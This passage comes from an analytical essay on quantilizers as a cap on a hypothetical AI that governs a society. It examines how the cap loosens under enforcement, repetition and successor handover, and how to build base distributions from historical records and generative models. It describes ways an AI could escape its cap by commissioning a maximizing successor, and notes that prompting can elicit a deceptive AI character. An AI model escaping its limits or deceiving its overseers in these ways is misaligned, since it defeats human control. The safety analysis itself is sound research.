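The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that an action does the same hidden harm whoever takes it. Let h(a) be the hidden harm of policy a when an ordinary government adopts it, and g(a) the hidden harm when a governing AI does. Designers can at best learn the average of h from history, but the harm to the society depends on g. If g is m times h for every policy, the expected hidden harm can reach m/q times the historical average, instead of 1/q times.

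Near-complete enforcement is one reason to expect a large m. Many laws are tolerable because the police rarely enforce them. Suppose a country makes it a crime to insult an official, and the police charge one offender in 50. A governing AI that reads every message and charges 49 in 50 would bring 49 times as many prosecutions under the same law. If the harm rises in proportion, the ceiling at q = 0.1 is 490 times the historical average. The harm may rise faster, since people who expect to be punished for any insult will also avoid lawful criticism.

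A governing AI might also apply one policy everywhere. Suppose 100 provinces each choose a farm policy independently, and one policy in 100 causes a famine. On average one province starves, and the other 99 can send food. The chance that all 100 starve is one in 10²⁰⁰. If the AI instead draws a single farm policy for all of them, the average number of starving provinces is still one, but there is a 1% chance that they all starve and none can send food. At q = 0.1 that chance could reach 10%.

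A neighbouring state gives people a refuge from a bad policy and a comparison they can use to show that it is bad. West Berlin did both for East Germans until 1961. Without a neighbour, a harmful policy could last much longer. If comparison usually gets a bad policy repealed within three years, and the policy would otherwise run for 30, its hidden harm is ten times as great without a neighbour, even though its text and enforcement are the same.

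A stricter design would define the base distribution over outcomes for the society and cap the probability ratio there. Enforcing the insult law against 98% of offenders would be a different action from enforcing it against 2%. Hardly any state has ever managed 98% enforcement, so it would have almost no base probability and the AI could rarely choose it. But the AI would have to forecast outcomes, and forecasting errors would weaken the cap. The cap would also rule out much of what makes a superintelligent administrator attractive, because complete and honest administration of a good law is just as rare. An easier version would keep the distribution over acts and leave enforcement to the existing police, courts and provinces, so that g stays close to h.

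### What repetition does to the cap

Governments make decisions one after another, and according to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a governing AI makes one decision a year at q = 0.1. Given everything that has happened so far, each decision can make an action at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. These factors multiply, so after twelve years a particular sequence of decisions can be up to 10¹² times as likely as under that distribution.

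Suppose that in any year an ordinary government has a 10% chance of taking some small step against independent courts, such as cutting their budget or lowering the retirement age for judges. If the years are independent, the chance that it takes such a step twelve years in a row is one in a trillion. But the steps may score well, because a government that meets fewer legal challenges carries out its programme faster. The quantilizer could then take all twelve with certainty, and a reviewer who checked the probability ratio every year would always find it within the limit.

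The result is much better if the hidden costs are independent and simply add. In that case the cost of each decision depends on that decision alone, and the guarantee applies to each year separately:

Σₜ E_Q[cₜ] ≤ (1/q) × Σₜ E_B[cₜ]

Here cₜ is the hidden cost of the decision in year t, E_Q is the average under the quantilizer and E_B is the average under the base distribution. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.01 a year, its total over twelve years is 0.12, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's total is at most 1.2. The ratio is at most 1/q however many years go by. The court example breaks the assumption because the twelfth step does far more harm after the other eleven than it would alone.

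Even when the ratio stays constant, the total risk grows with the number of decisions. Suppose one base action in 100,000 is catastrophic and q = 0.1, so the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000 per decision. An AI that makes 100 decisions a year for fifty years makes 5,000 decisions. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5% under the base distribution and can reach 39% under the quantilizer.

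Designers could avoid the multiplication by treating all fifty years as a single action. The AI would draw fifty-year programmes from the base distribution and pick one at random from the top 1%. No programme could become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but the AI would have very little influence. Picking from the top 1% gives it 6.6 bits of choice, which over fifty years is about 0.13 bits a year, or one halving of the options every seven and a half years.

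| How often the AI draws | q for each draw | Highest probability ratio for a fifty-year sequence | Bits of choice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in fifty years | 0.01 | 100 | 0.13 |
| Once a decade | 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 0.66 |
| Once a year | 0.1 | 10⁵⁰ | 3.3 |
| Once a month | 0.1 | 10⁶⁰⁰ | 40 |

An AI that drew every year could keep the fifty-year cap at 100 only by setting q to about 0.91, which discards the worst 9% of options each year. If yearly scores are independent and follow the same bell curve as the budget provisions, the yearly draws raise the fifty-year total by about 9 points, compared with about 19 for the single draw.

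But a fixed fifty-year programme can't respond to a war or a new disease. The AI would have to sample contingent plans, which specify what to do in every possible circumstance, and no government has ever written a fifty-year one. The designers would also have to keep the base distribution fixed, because rebasing (replacing it with one based on the AI's own recent policies) would loosen the cap further.

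### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed quantilal control, a method that falls between capping each decision and capping whole histories. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states and actions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

The designers supply a reference plan, a rule for how a trusted decision-maker would act, which serves as the base distribution. Every state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The total hidden penalty is a weighted sum over the states the society passes through, and later states can count for less. Taylor had studied a series of separate games whose scores and penalties add up. Kosoy's version is more general because one decision can change the situation in which the next is made. It still assumes that a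 state's penalty doesn't depend on how the society got there.

An imagined adversary sets the penalties, subject only to the condition that their average under the reference plan is at most 1. Kosoy proves that the plan with the best guarantee is the one that maximizes

average reward − η × (largest ratio)

where η is the weight on hidden cost. The ratio for a state is the share of time that the AI's plan spends there divided by the share that the reference plan spends there. The largest ratio matters because the adversary can do most damage by putting the whole penalty on that state.

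In one example, a society can be in ordinary times, an economic boom or a state of emergency. The flawed score gives these states 0, 1 and 2 respectively, because emergency decrees improve the indicators quickly. Here η is 0.05.

| Plan | Time in ordinary conditions | Time in a boom | Time in an emergency | Average score | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plan | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.06 |
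| Mostly boom | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Permanent emergency | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 100 | −3.00 |

An ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 would produce the middle plan by taking the best-scoring 10% of the reference plan's time and scaling it up tenfold. A real country can't move between states at will, so it may be unable to divide its time in those proportions, and the best available plan may not correspond to any simple top fraction.

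Because the cap applies to time spent in each state, it does not loosen as the years pass. If the states record how independent the courts are, a plan that weakens the courts will leave society without independent courts for far longer than the reference plan would, and its guaranteed value will fall accordingly. A plan that could reach a state the reference plan never reaches has no guarantee. Kosoy also shows that the guaranteed value converges to a limit as the AI gives more and more weight to the distant future, provided the reference plan follows the same rule at every date.

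The weak point is the choice of states. A tenth consecutive year of emergency rule is probably worse than the first, so the state would have to include how long the emergency has lasted. Each such addition creates more states that the reference plan rarely visits, which raises the ratios. If the state included the whole past, every state would correspond to a single history, so the cap would apply to whole histories and the AI would have as little influence as it has with one draw every fifty years.

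Kosoy gave an algorithm that computes the guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the model. Her follow-up, *computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that the plan itself can also be found exactly in polynomial time. So quantilizing over many steps is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. This result is of limited use for a society, because nobody could list its possible states, and the method assumes that the AI already knows how each action changes them. Kosoy left unknown environments and hidden states for later work. The best quantilal plan also depends on the starting point, which an ordinary optimal plan need not, so two countries with the same reference plan might need different quantilal plans.

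### Quantilizing when some rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much false readings can reduce their agent's performance. In the simplest case, where the agent settles in one well-scoring state, its average shortfall is at most 1 − (1 − √f)² on a scale from 0 to 1, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If f is 0.1%, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have a shortfall close to 1.

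But the assumptions are generous. The agent can reach every state from every other, so it never falls into a trap, and it can stay wherever it likes. At least half of the states that might be corrupt also have a true reward of one half or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the condition about staying put usually fails outside toy problems. Politics has traps, such as extinction and perhaps a permanent dictatorship.

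Choosing at random among complete plans with high rewards can fail when one corrupt state appears to give a high reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it. Most high-scoring plans may then get their reward from that state, so a random choice among them will probably make the same mistake. For a government, the corrupt state might be one in which a false harvest statistic makes dozens of different farm programmes look successful.

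Their remedy is for the agent to look for plans that get their reward from non-overlapping groups of states. The agent then picks one of these states at random and follows the plan that gets reward from it. This favours plans with many sources of reward, which are less likely to depend entirely on false readings.

The general guarantee is much weaker than the simple one. If each plan guarantees an observed reward of only 0.2, and one in 50 of the states supporting the plans is corrupt, the average shortfall can be as high as 0.80. Figures this low are likely because an agent that has to travel between good states spends little time in any of them. The method is also impractical because the agent must estimate the value of every possible plan.

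Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a grid of 25 squares. One square had a reading of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four goal squares, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the cutoff for a good enough score. With one goal square, the quantilizing agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38. The theorem's recommended cutoff, 0.8, gave the lowest true reward with one goal square and the highest with four, probably because the theorem assumes that good states are common.

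The results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39 even with four goal squares. A quantilizing agent settles permanently on one square, so with four goal squares and one corrupt square to choose from, about one run in five should end on the corrupt one. A society gets only one run, so it can't average over 100 of them as an experimenter can.

### Successors that do not quantilize

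One decision could remove the cap from every later one. A governing AI might build a new system to take over some of its work. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to make that system a quantilizer. A quantilizer's caution comes from its base distribution and final random pick, and neither is part of the score, so caution doesn't affect how the AI ranks possible successors.

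Suppose the base distribution gives a probability of 0.1% each to commissioning a planning system that maximizes and commissioning one that quantilizes. If the AI quantilizes with q = 0.01 and both options are in the top 1% by score, it picks each with a probability of 10%. The maximizing system may well score higher, since it gets more of whatever the score measures. If the cutoff falls between the two, the AI still picks the maximizing system with a probability of 10% but never picks the quantilizing one. A handover may also be hard to reverse. If the AI faces the same choice twelve times, it has a 72% chance of handing over to a maximizer at least once.

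In MIRI's summary, Taylor replies that handing over to a maximizer can be bizarre under the base distribution. If a handover has a base probability of one in a billion, then at q = 0.01 its chance is at most one in 10 million for each decision and one in 2,000 over 5,000 decisions. If the base probability is one in a million, the upper limit over 5,000 decisions is 39%. The reply works only if the designers can make the base probability extremely small and have some way to check it.

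Self-modification may be the easier case. Human officials are not quantilizers, so no human act corresponds to an AI rewriting its own selection rule. A distribution drawn strictly from human conduct would therefore leave out such rewriting, though a trained approximation might still give it a small probability.

Commissioning a successor AI is harder to exclude, because governments delegate routinely. When a human government sets up an agency to reduce road deaths, it gets an office with a budget and an accountable minister. The same decision by a governing AI could produce a system that pursues the target without limit, perhaps by keeping people at home. A cap on acts would treat the two decisions as the same, while a cap on outcomes could distinguish them if the forecast were good enough. As ministries buy more software that optimizes targets, handing decisions to an optimizer becomes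 more common, and a base distribution drawn from recent practice protects less against it.

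## The record of human institutions as the base distribution

History is the most obvious source of a trusted distribution of policies. Governments have tried an enormous number of laws and administrative systems, and people know something about the results of many of them. A governing AI could draw its candidate policies from that record.

### Building the distribution from data

Suppose the designers choose the country-year as their unit, so that France in 1936 is one action and France in 1937 is another. They describe each country-year by the rules then in force, give each an equal probability, and let the AI draw from the collection. They also need to estimate the average hidden harm of a draw, because the guaranteed limit on the AI's expected hidden harm is 1/q times that average. They would base the estimate on catalogues of famines, wars and massacres.

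V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) could supply much of the description. The project asks experts to score countries on matters such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials, usually with at least five experts per question. Its index of liberal democracy covers 25,464 country-years between 1789 and 2025, and V-Dem (2026) offers 531 indicators. But the scores for a given year can change between versions because, according to V-Dem's *Download the data*, experts can revise their past ratings and some experts leave. A base distribution built on these scores would shift with each release, even for the nineteenth century.

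The scores also depend on the formula used to combine their components. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, build the index of electoral democracy from five components, including clean elections and free expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the components, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The other half is their product, which falls to zero if any component does. Other reasonable formulas rank countries almost identically but give different average scores, so the number of countries below any fixed danger line depends on which formula is used.

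The V-Dem dataset describes how rulers govern and has much less on what they decide about taxes, medicine or grain. A government also can't enact a score, so an AI that drew "press freedom, 0.4" would still need to know which laws and habits produced it.

The Comparative Constitutions Project, directed by the political scientists Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, comes closer to a list of actions because it codes the provisions of national constitutions since 1789. It does not record whether governments follow those provisions. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, and an AI could not learn from its text about the purges under way at the time.

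Seshat, a databank of past societies, reaches back to the Neolithic. Its researchers code features such as population and layers of administration for a sample of regions. The coding is coarse and has many gaps. It records whether a state had full-time officials, for instance, but not how they managed the grain stores. In 2019 a team using Seshat reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods came after societies had grown complex. Critics pointed out that the analysis had counted many missing entries as absence of the belief, and the team retracted the paper in 2021.

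Records of disasters also have gaps. The World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, catalogues famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025), in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, say they chose that threshold mainly to keep the work manageable, and it excludes severe famines in small populations. A famine on the Pacific island of Tikopia in 1953 killed 280 of 1,753 people, or 16%. The catalogue leaves it out but includes China's Great Leap famine, which killed about 36 million people, between 5% and 6% of the population. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher also give a rule of thumb that data are worse for more severe emergencies.

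Mass killing is harder still to define. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) covers the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year, by an armed force in their own country, because they belonged to a particular group. It leaves out cross-border killings and countries with half a million people or fewer. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) starts at 25 deaths a year but requires evidence that the killers meant to destroy the group or make it fear for its survival. It counts 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) counts 43 atrocities since 1945 that each killed at least 50,000 civilians. A designer could use either count as the record of mass killing, though the first is almost five times the second.

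### The same famines by country, by person and by period

The designers also have to decide what unit to count. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, about five great famines began in each decade from 1870 to the middle of the twentieth century, and about four in each decade after 1950. Famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. The rates below are rough because they assume 170 countries throughout, counting colonies as countries, and an average world population of 2 billion before 1970 and 6 billion after.

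| What counts once | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country in one year | 0.29% have a new great famine (1870–1950) | 0.24% (1950–2020) | 1.2 times |
| A country over the whole period | At most 24% have a great famine (1870–1950) | At most 16% (1950–2020) | About 1.4 times |
| A person in one year | 0.065% die of famine (1870–1970) | 0.003% (1970–2022) | More than 20 times |

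Famine occurs in nearly as large a share of country-years as it did in the late nineteenth century, but the share of people who die in one has fallen almost to zero. Recent famines have killed far fewer people, and the world's population has grown. Our World in Data's chart of famine deaths per 100,000 people shows a sharp fall in the late twentieth century. The rate for whole countries is an upper limit, because some countries, including China and Ethiopia, have had several great famines.

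Each way of counting has a reasonable use. Counting country-years suits an AI that draws one year's policy for one country. Counting people suits designers who care about how many die. Counting each polity once would give Tikopia the same weight as China, which makes sense if designers worry that a society might destroy itself, since a small society can do that as easily as a large one.

A country in 1990 had vaccines, lorries and foreign aid that a country in 1890 lacked, which is a reason to use only recent decades. But a short period may be unusually lucky. The World Peace Foundation notes that famines killed as many people in the last five years as in the whole of 1990–2000. A designer who took the early 2000s as typical would have underestimated the rate of famine deaths.

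### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can change with the class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem arise for other accounts of probability as well as for those that define it as a frequency, including the account that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So the designers could not avoid the problem by calling the base probabilities their own best judgment.

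India's estimated risk of a new mass killing, for example, depends on whether it is treated as an average country. About 1.4% of countries have a new mass killing in any year, and the Early Warning Project puts the average risk over two years at 1.6%. But populous countries have had more mass killings than small ones. The project's model takes account of India's size, politics and history, and a later edition gives India a 7.5% risk before the end of 2026, as The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports.

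Weighting also changes the world average. India adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the average risk if each of the 168 countries counts equally, but about 1.3 points if each person does, because roughly 18% of the world's people live there. That is almost as much as the whole average when countries count equally.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who makes predictions about many cases at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, though these tools cannot settle the probability of an individual case. A governing AI that approved thousands of building permits could check its forecasts against the results and correct them. But a constitution for a whole civilization is an individual case, and a civilization under a single government does not clearly belong to any class found in history.

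### Applying the 1/q bound

Even the lowest of these rates leads to an uncomfortable limit. The table treats one year of government as one draw and applies the bound to four kinds of disaster.

| Disaster | Yearly rate in the record | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Ceiling at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mass killing, per country | 1.4% | 14% | 100% |
| New great famine, per country since 1950 | 0.24% | 2.4% | 24% |
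| Fall of more than 0.18 in liberal democracy, per country | 0.14% | 1.4% | 14% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War, for the whole world | 0.6% | 6% | 62% |

The democracy figure comes from V-Dem, whose index runs from 0 to 1. The United States' score fell by 0.18 between 2024 and 2025, and only 36 of the 25,464 country-years show a larger fall. The war figure comes from a statistical model of wars between states. At q = 0.01, keeping the risk per decision to 1 in 10,000 requires a base rate no higher than one in a million, and even the lowest rate in the table is 1,400 times that.

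One reason to think the ceilings are too high is that some disasters in the record were not the policy of the country that suffered them. The largest one-year fall in V-Dem's data is the Netherlands' in 1940, when Germany invaded. A distribution over Dutch policies should not include the invasion, although a distribution over outcomes would have to include it.

The risk also approaches the ceiling only if disastrous policies score well, so the dangerous policies in the record are those that looked excellent when governments adopted them. In 1958, Chinese officials reported enormous harvests from the new people's communes. An AI that trusted those reports would have ranked the communes near the top, bringing the true risk close to the ceiling.

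The ceilings may also be too low. Conley and Hazlett find that 26% of the largest atrocities since 1945 ended when an army drove the perpetrators from power. If a governing AI ran the whole world, there might be no army to remove it, so the same policy could do more harm than it did in the record.

### Losses that a few events dominate

The guarantee depends on the average hidden harm of a draw. A sample of a few hundred gives a good estimate of the average for some quantities, such as adult height, but not for losses from war.

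Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measured by battle deaths. Three-quarters of them killed fewer than about 26,600 people. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 600 times that number. It alone adds 175,000 deaths to the average per war, so an average calculated in 1938 would have been much lower.

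He found that the sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53). Adding up the probabilities above a given size gives

P(more than x deaths) ∝ x^(−0.53)

A war that kills ten times as many people is only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4), so each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as much to the expected death toll as the step before it. The total grows without limit, so the formula has no finite average, which is an extreme form of heavy tail.

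Clauset illustrates the effect by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random would for a long time get a steady average that was much too low, until the sample happened to include a giant.

A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to estimate it from 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They rescaled each death toll to today's population, then stretched the scale so that a war that killed everybody would lie at infinity while ordinary wars hardly moved. They fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve to the stretched data,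 converted the curve back, and calculated the average it implies, which they call the shadow mean.

For conflicts equivalent to at least 145,000 deaths today, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, while the shadow mean, an estimate of the true average, is 36.9 million, or 2.1 times as high. Including conflicts down to 50,000 deaths raises that ratio to 2.9. With the original, unscaled death tolls, the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 7.5. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), puts the true average at three or more times the observed one.

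An error of this size matters for the choice of q. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, designers who put the average hidden cost at 0.1 when it was really 0.3 would expect a guaranteed value of 0.9, but the actual guarantee would be −0.2. Even perfect records would not prevent this mistake, because with heavy tails most of the average comes from events too rare to appear in the records.

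Famine deaths follow the same pattern. When de Waal and colleagues switched from the lowest credible estimate of each death toll to the most credible one, their figure for the Great Leap famine rose from 25 million to 36 million. That increase of 11 million for one famine is larger than all the famine deaths recorded between 1970 and 2022.

### The dispute over the risk of war

These estimates are part of a long argument about whether the world has become more peaceful. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries, measuring wars against the population of their time. If he is right, the designers could estimate the disaster rate from recent decades and get a much lower figure.

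Clauset tested whether the pattern of wars changed after 1945. He kept the dates of the 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the whole record, so the simulated histories had no trend. About 62% of them contained a stretch at least as calm as 1940–2003, which had only five large wars in 64 years. He estimates that the calm would have to last about another century before it counted as evidence of a lasting change. His model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

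He also questions measuring violence per capita. There is little evidence that violence grows in proportion to population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen worse. Because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Cirillo and Taleb add that wars with more than 5 million deaths have come about 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence of a decline.

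Neither analysis shows that the risk is constant. Clauset says his results can rule out only a dramatic change. The statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort and the political scientist Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, who modelled wars of all sizes and not just the largest, found evidence of an improvement around 1950. The historical data are also poor. Cirillo and Taleb note that the estimate of 13 million deaths in China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century could be ten times too high, partly because a shortage of officials may have reduced the number of people counted in the tax census.

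Cirillo and Taleb answer that their results hardly change when they delete up to 10% of the large conflicts at random or vary the death tolls between the lowest and highest estimates. This is reassuring about random errors, but it doesn't test for an error that shifts all ancient death tolls in the same direction, such as habitual exaggeration by chroniclers.

Recent figures don't settle whether wars have become rarer. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, and about 245,000 battle-related deaths. That death toll is high by recent standards but far below that of 1943. For designers, the disagreement about the trend may matter less than the agreement that the tail is heavy, which makes the average unreliable whatever the trend.

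### The case for institutions that lasted

An average over all of history may be a poor base distribution. Designers could instead give most of the probability to institutions that have lasted, on the theory that lasting is a kind of test. Edmund Burke made the classic argument for this in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that any one person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to rely on what many generations have accumulated, even when they cannot explain why it works.

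The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a mechanism for the argument. Many useful rules, such as those of the common law or the market, grew out of many people's actions without anyone designing them. Groups that happened to follow good rules prospered, and others copied them or fell behind. The rules therefore contain knowledge that no single person has.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), a book on cultural evolution, or how customs spread and change, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. A shorter process would remove the bitter taste and save much work, but leave enough poison to cause illness years later. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the full method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem there.

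When societies keep or drop practices according to their results, the selection depends on what happens to people, including effects nobody has measured. It can therefore remove harms that a designer would never think to list. A quantilizer needs a base distribution shaped by this kind of selection, because its score may omit such harms. For example, a score that counted only taste and labour would favour a shorter way of preparing a food over a traditional method that guards against a harm the score leaves out.

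It is unclear how far this extends to governments. Thousands of households prepared manioc every week for centuries, so bad methods had many chances to show their effects. By the Comparative Constitutions Project's count, countries have adopted only about 900 national constitutions since 1789, and many of those borrowed from earlier ones. Selection is also poor at removing policies that are harmless for a century and then ruinous. If a single institution has run for 300 years without disaster, we can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that its yearly risk is below about 1%. At q = 0.1, the AI's risk could be up to ten times higher, or 10% a year.

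### Survivors, elites and failed plans

Pooling many old institutions can set the upper limit on risk far too low, because the survivors are a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 societies adopt an institution that carries a 1% chance of ruin each year. After 300 years, about 49 of them are left. A historian who knows only those 49 sees 14,700 society-years without a disaster and concludes that the yearly risk is below about 0.02%, when it is actually about fifty times higher.

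Real records have this flaw because destroyed societies leave little behind. Cirillo and Taleb have no data on wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived. Datasets that begin in 1946 miss the destruction of many indigenous peoples, and Butcher and colleagues suggest that the complete destruction of groups may have been more common in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than after 1945. The German campaign against the Herero and Nama in what is now Namibia killed more than half of both peoples, but the famine catalogue leaves it out because the death toll, between 40,000 and 80,000, is too small.

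Institutions can also last for reasons unrelated to the public good. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that institutions which extract wealth for a small elite can persist because the elite uses that wealth to keep power and blocks changes that would threaten it. Spanish Peru's mita, which forced a share of the men in highland villages to work in the silver and mercury mines, lasted from 1573 to 1812, so it did well by Burke's test. The people who suffered from it had no way to end it, so its long survival reflects the strength of its defenders more than its effects.

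The evolutionary argument is weaker when one group makes the rules and another bears the costs. Manioc processing gets better because the people who do it badly fall ill, but bad results don't improve the rules when the rule-makers don't bear the costs. Designers might therefore trust old institutions more where the people who lived under them could leave or vote them out. But few states before the twentieth century would qualify, so designers would lose most of the record.

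Policies that failed quickly pose a different danger. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott examined schemes such as Soviet collective farming and the mass resettlement of Tanzanian villagers in the 1970s. He argued that the worst disasters happened when planners with great confidence in science and technology had an authoritarian state behind them and faced a society too weak to resist. The planners simplified villages and farms so that officials could count and control them, which destroyed local knowledge that the plans had left out.

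Schemes like these are a small part of the historical record, but a quantilizer would probably pick them more often than their share of it. They promised large gains on whatever the planners measured, so a score built on similar measures would rank them in the top few percent. Weighting by survival would remove some of them, and designers could delete the famous failures, but similar plans that no government has tried long enough to see fail would remain. Scott's argument has limits, since some ambitious central programmes, such as the eradication of smallpox, succeeded.

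### What the record cannot contain

In 1892 no self-governing country let women vote in national elections, but New Zealand adopted women's suffrage in 1893. A quantilizer drawing strictly from the national governments of 1892 could not have chosen it, because it would have had probability zero in the base distribution. The same rule protects society from disastrous policies that no government has tried, but it does so by excluding every untried policy, good or bad.

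Most combinations of familiar rules are also untried. Twenty yes-or-no provisions can combine in about a million ways, and V-Dem's liberal democracy index covers 25,464 country-years, so at least 97% of the combinations have never occurred in those country-years. Designers could let the AI mix provisions from different countries, but then it would draw combinations that no society has lived under, and the record of disasters can't be used to estimate how often those fail.

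New technology is the harder case because the AI cannot refuse to act. It may have to set rules for engineered viruses or for other AI systems, and no government before the late twentieth century had a policy on either. The designers could use the nearest precedent, such as the rules for explosives or dangerous chemicals, but choosing it is another reference class problem. The precedent may also mislead, since rules for explosives were not written for something that can reproduce.

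Nuclear weapons have the longest record of any technology that could destroy a civilization. No country has used one in war since 1945. Those 81 years are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk of nuclear war has been below about 4%, assuming the risk has been constant. At q = 0.1, the ceiling on the yearly risk from an AI drawing from those years of nuclear policy would be ten times as high, or nearly 40%.

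## A model that imitates human governments as the base distribution

The historical record gives zero probability to policies that nobody has tried. A model trained on that record could give some of them a positive probability, because it predicts what a human government would do in circumstances that have never arisen. Taylor suggested using a model of human behavior as the base distribution for quantilizers in general.

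The designers would collect laws, budgets, cabinet papers and debates, along with descriptions of the circumstances in which officials produced them, and train a generative model to predict the documents from the circumstances. They would then give the model a description of today's circumstances and sample, say, 10,000 draft policies. The share of drafts that contain a given policy approximates its base probability. The governing AI would quantilize over the drafts.

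A model that imitates human governments could have proposed women's suffrage in 1892, a year before New Zealand adopted it. Several parliaments had debated bills for it, so a model trained on those debates would probably have given the idea a small probability. Such a model could also propose disastrous policies that have never been tried, and designers could not use a catalogue of past policies to estimate how often it would.

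*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitating people from predicting them. There is no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the ability of the people it copies. A model that predicts people could describe the work of experts who don't exist yet, but only work that some conceivable person could do. Designers could ask, for example, what a parliament would pass in 2060 after three more decades of pension research. The answer might be better than any existing policy, but nobody could check it against a real parliament of 2060.

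### Asking for a good government

Designers would want a better model than the average government. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* writes the base distribution for a task as

P(action | a good human attempts the task)

The post suggests getting this from a large language model with a prompt that begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish" and then names the task. The model continues the text by describing how such a person would do the task. For a society, the equivalent would be to prompt the model for a good government's plans.

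The prompt can elicit the wrong character, because a bad person who thinks he is good could write text that fits it just as well. This problem is worse for governments, since nearly all of them describe themselves as good. Suppose 5% of the drafts imitate a regime that promises prosperity and jails its critics. If the score is calculated as though the promises will be kept, these drafts will rank near the top. At q = 0.1 the AI picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of drafts, which could include all of these, so its chance of choosing such a regime's policy could reach 50%.

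The post also considers asking for a person who is "extremely capable" as well as good. This should bring better plans, but also more dangerous ones. The model might play a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best adds another danger, because it brings in characters that the model rarely produces. The worst character the post describes is a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning human biologist.

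Conditioning also uses up some of the safety margin. Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted language model is like a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would write that prompt. The reason is a basic fact about conditional probability:

P(a | c) ≤ P(a) / P(c)

Conditioning on a prompt gives P(a | c) ≤ P(a)/P(c), where a is an action and c is the condition in the prompt. This is the quantilizer's cap with P(c) in place of q. If one government document in 1,000 fits the prompt, the prompt alone can make a policy up to 1,000 times as likely as it is among government documents in general. Quantilizing afterwards at q = 0.1 raises the limit to 10,000. A well-chosen prompt should make catastrophic policies rarer, but the designers would have to show that separately.

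Designers could condition the model on what governments did rather than on what they said about themselves, since conduct may be harder to fake. For example, they could restrict the model to laws that passed after a long public consultation or with votes from the opposition. A government can stage a consultation, but that takes more effort than claiming good intentions. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) tested imitation conditioned on the expert's carefulness, in a simple grid world where the human entered the degree of carefulness directly.

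A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed reaching high ability gradually, by feeding the model's outputs back into its training data so that its typical output keeps improving. This is a form of rebasing. If each round keeps the best half of the outputs, a policy can become twice as likely each round, and 1,024 times as likely after ten. The post's author was not much reassured, since a gradual path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous system.

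### A perfect predictor leaves nothing to rank

One commenter on Taylor's work raised a puzzle about imitation. A very good model should predict with near certainty what a person will do in a given situation. The base distribution then puts nearly all its probability on one action, and a quantilizer has almost nothing to choose between. A less accurate model will produce more varied actions, but the variety will reflect flaws in the learning method more than anything about the person.

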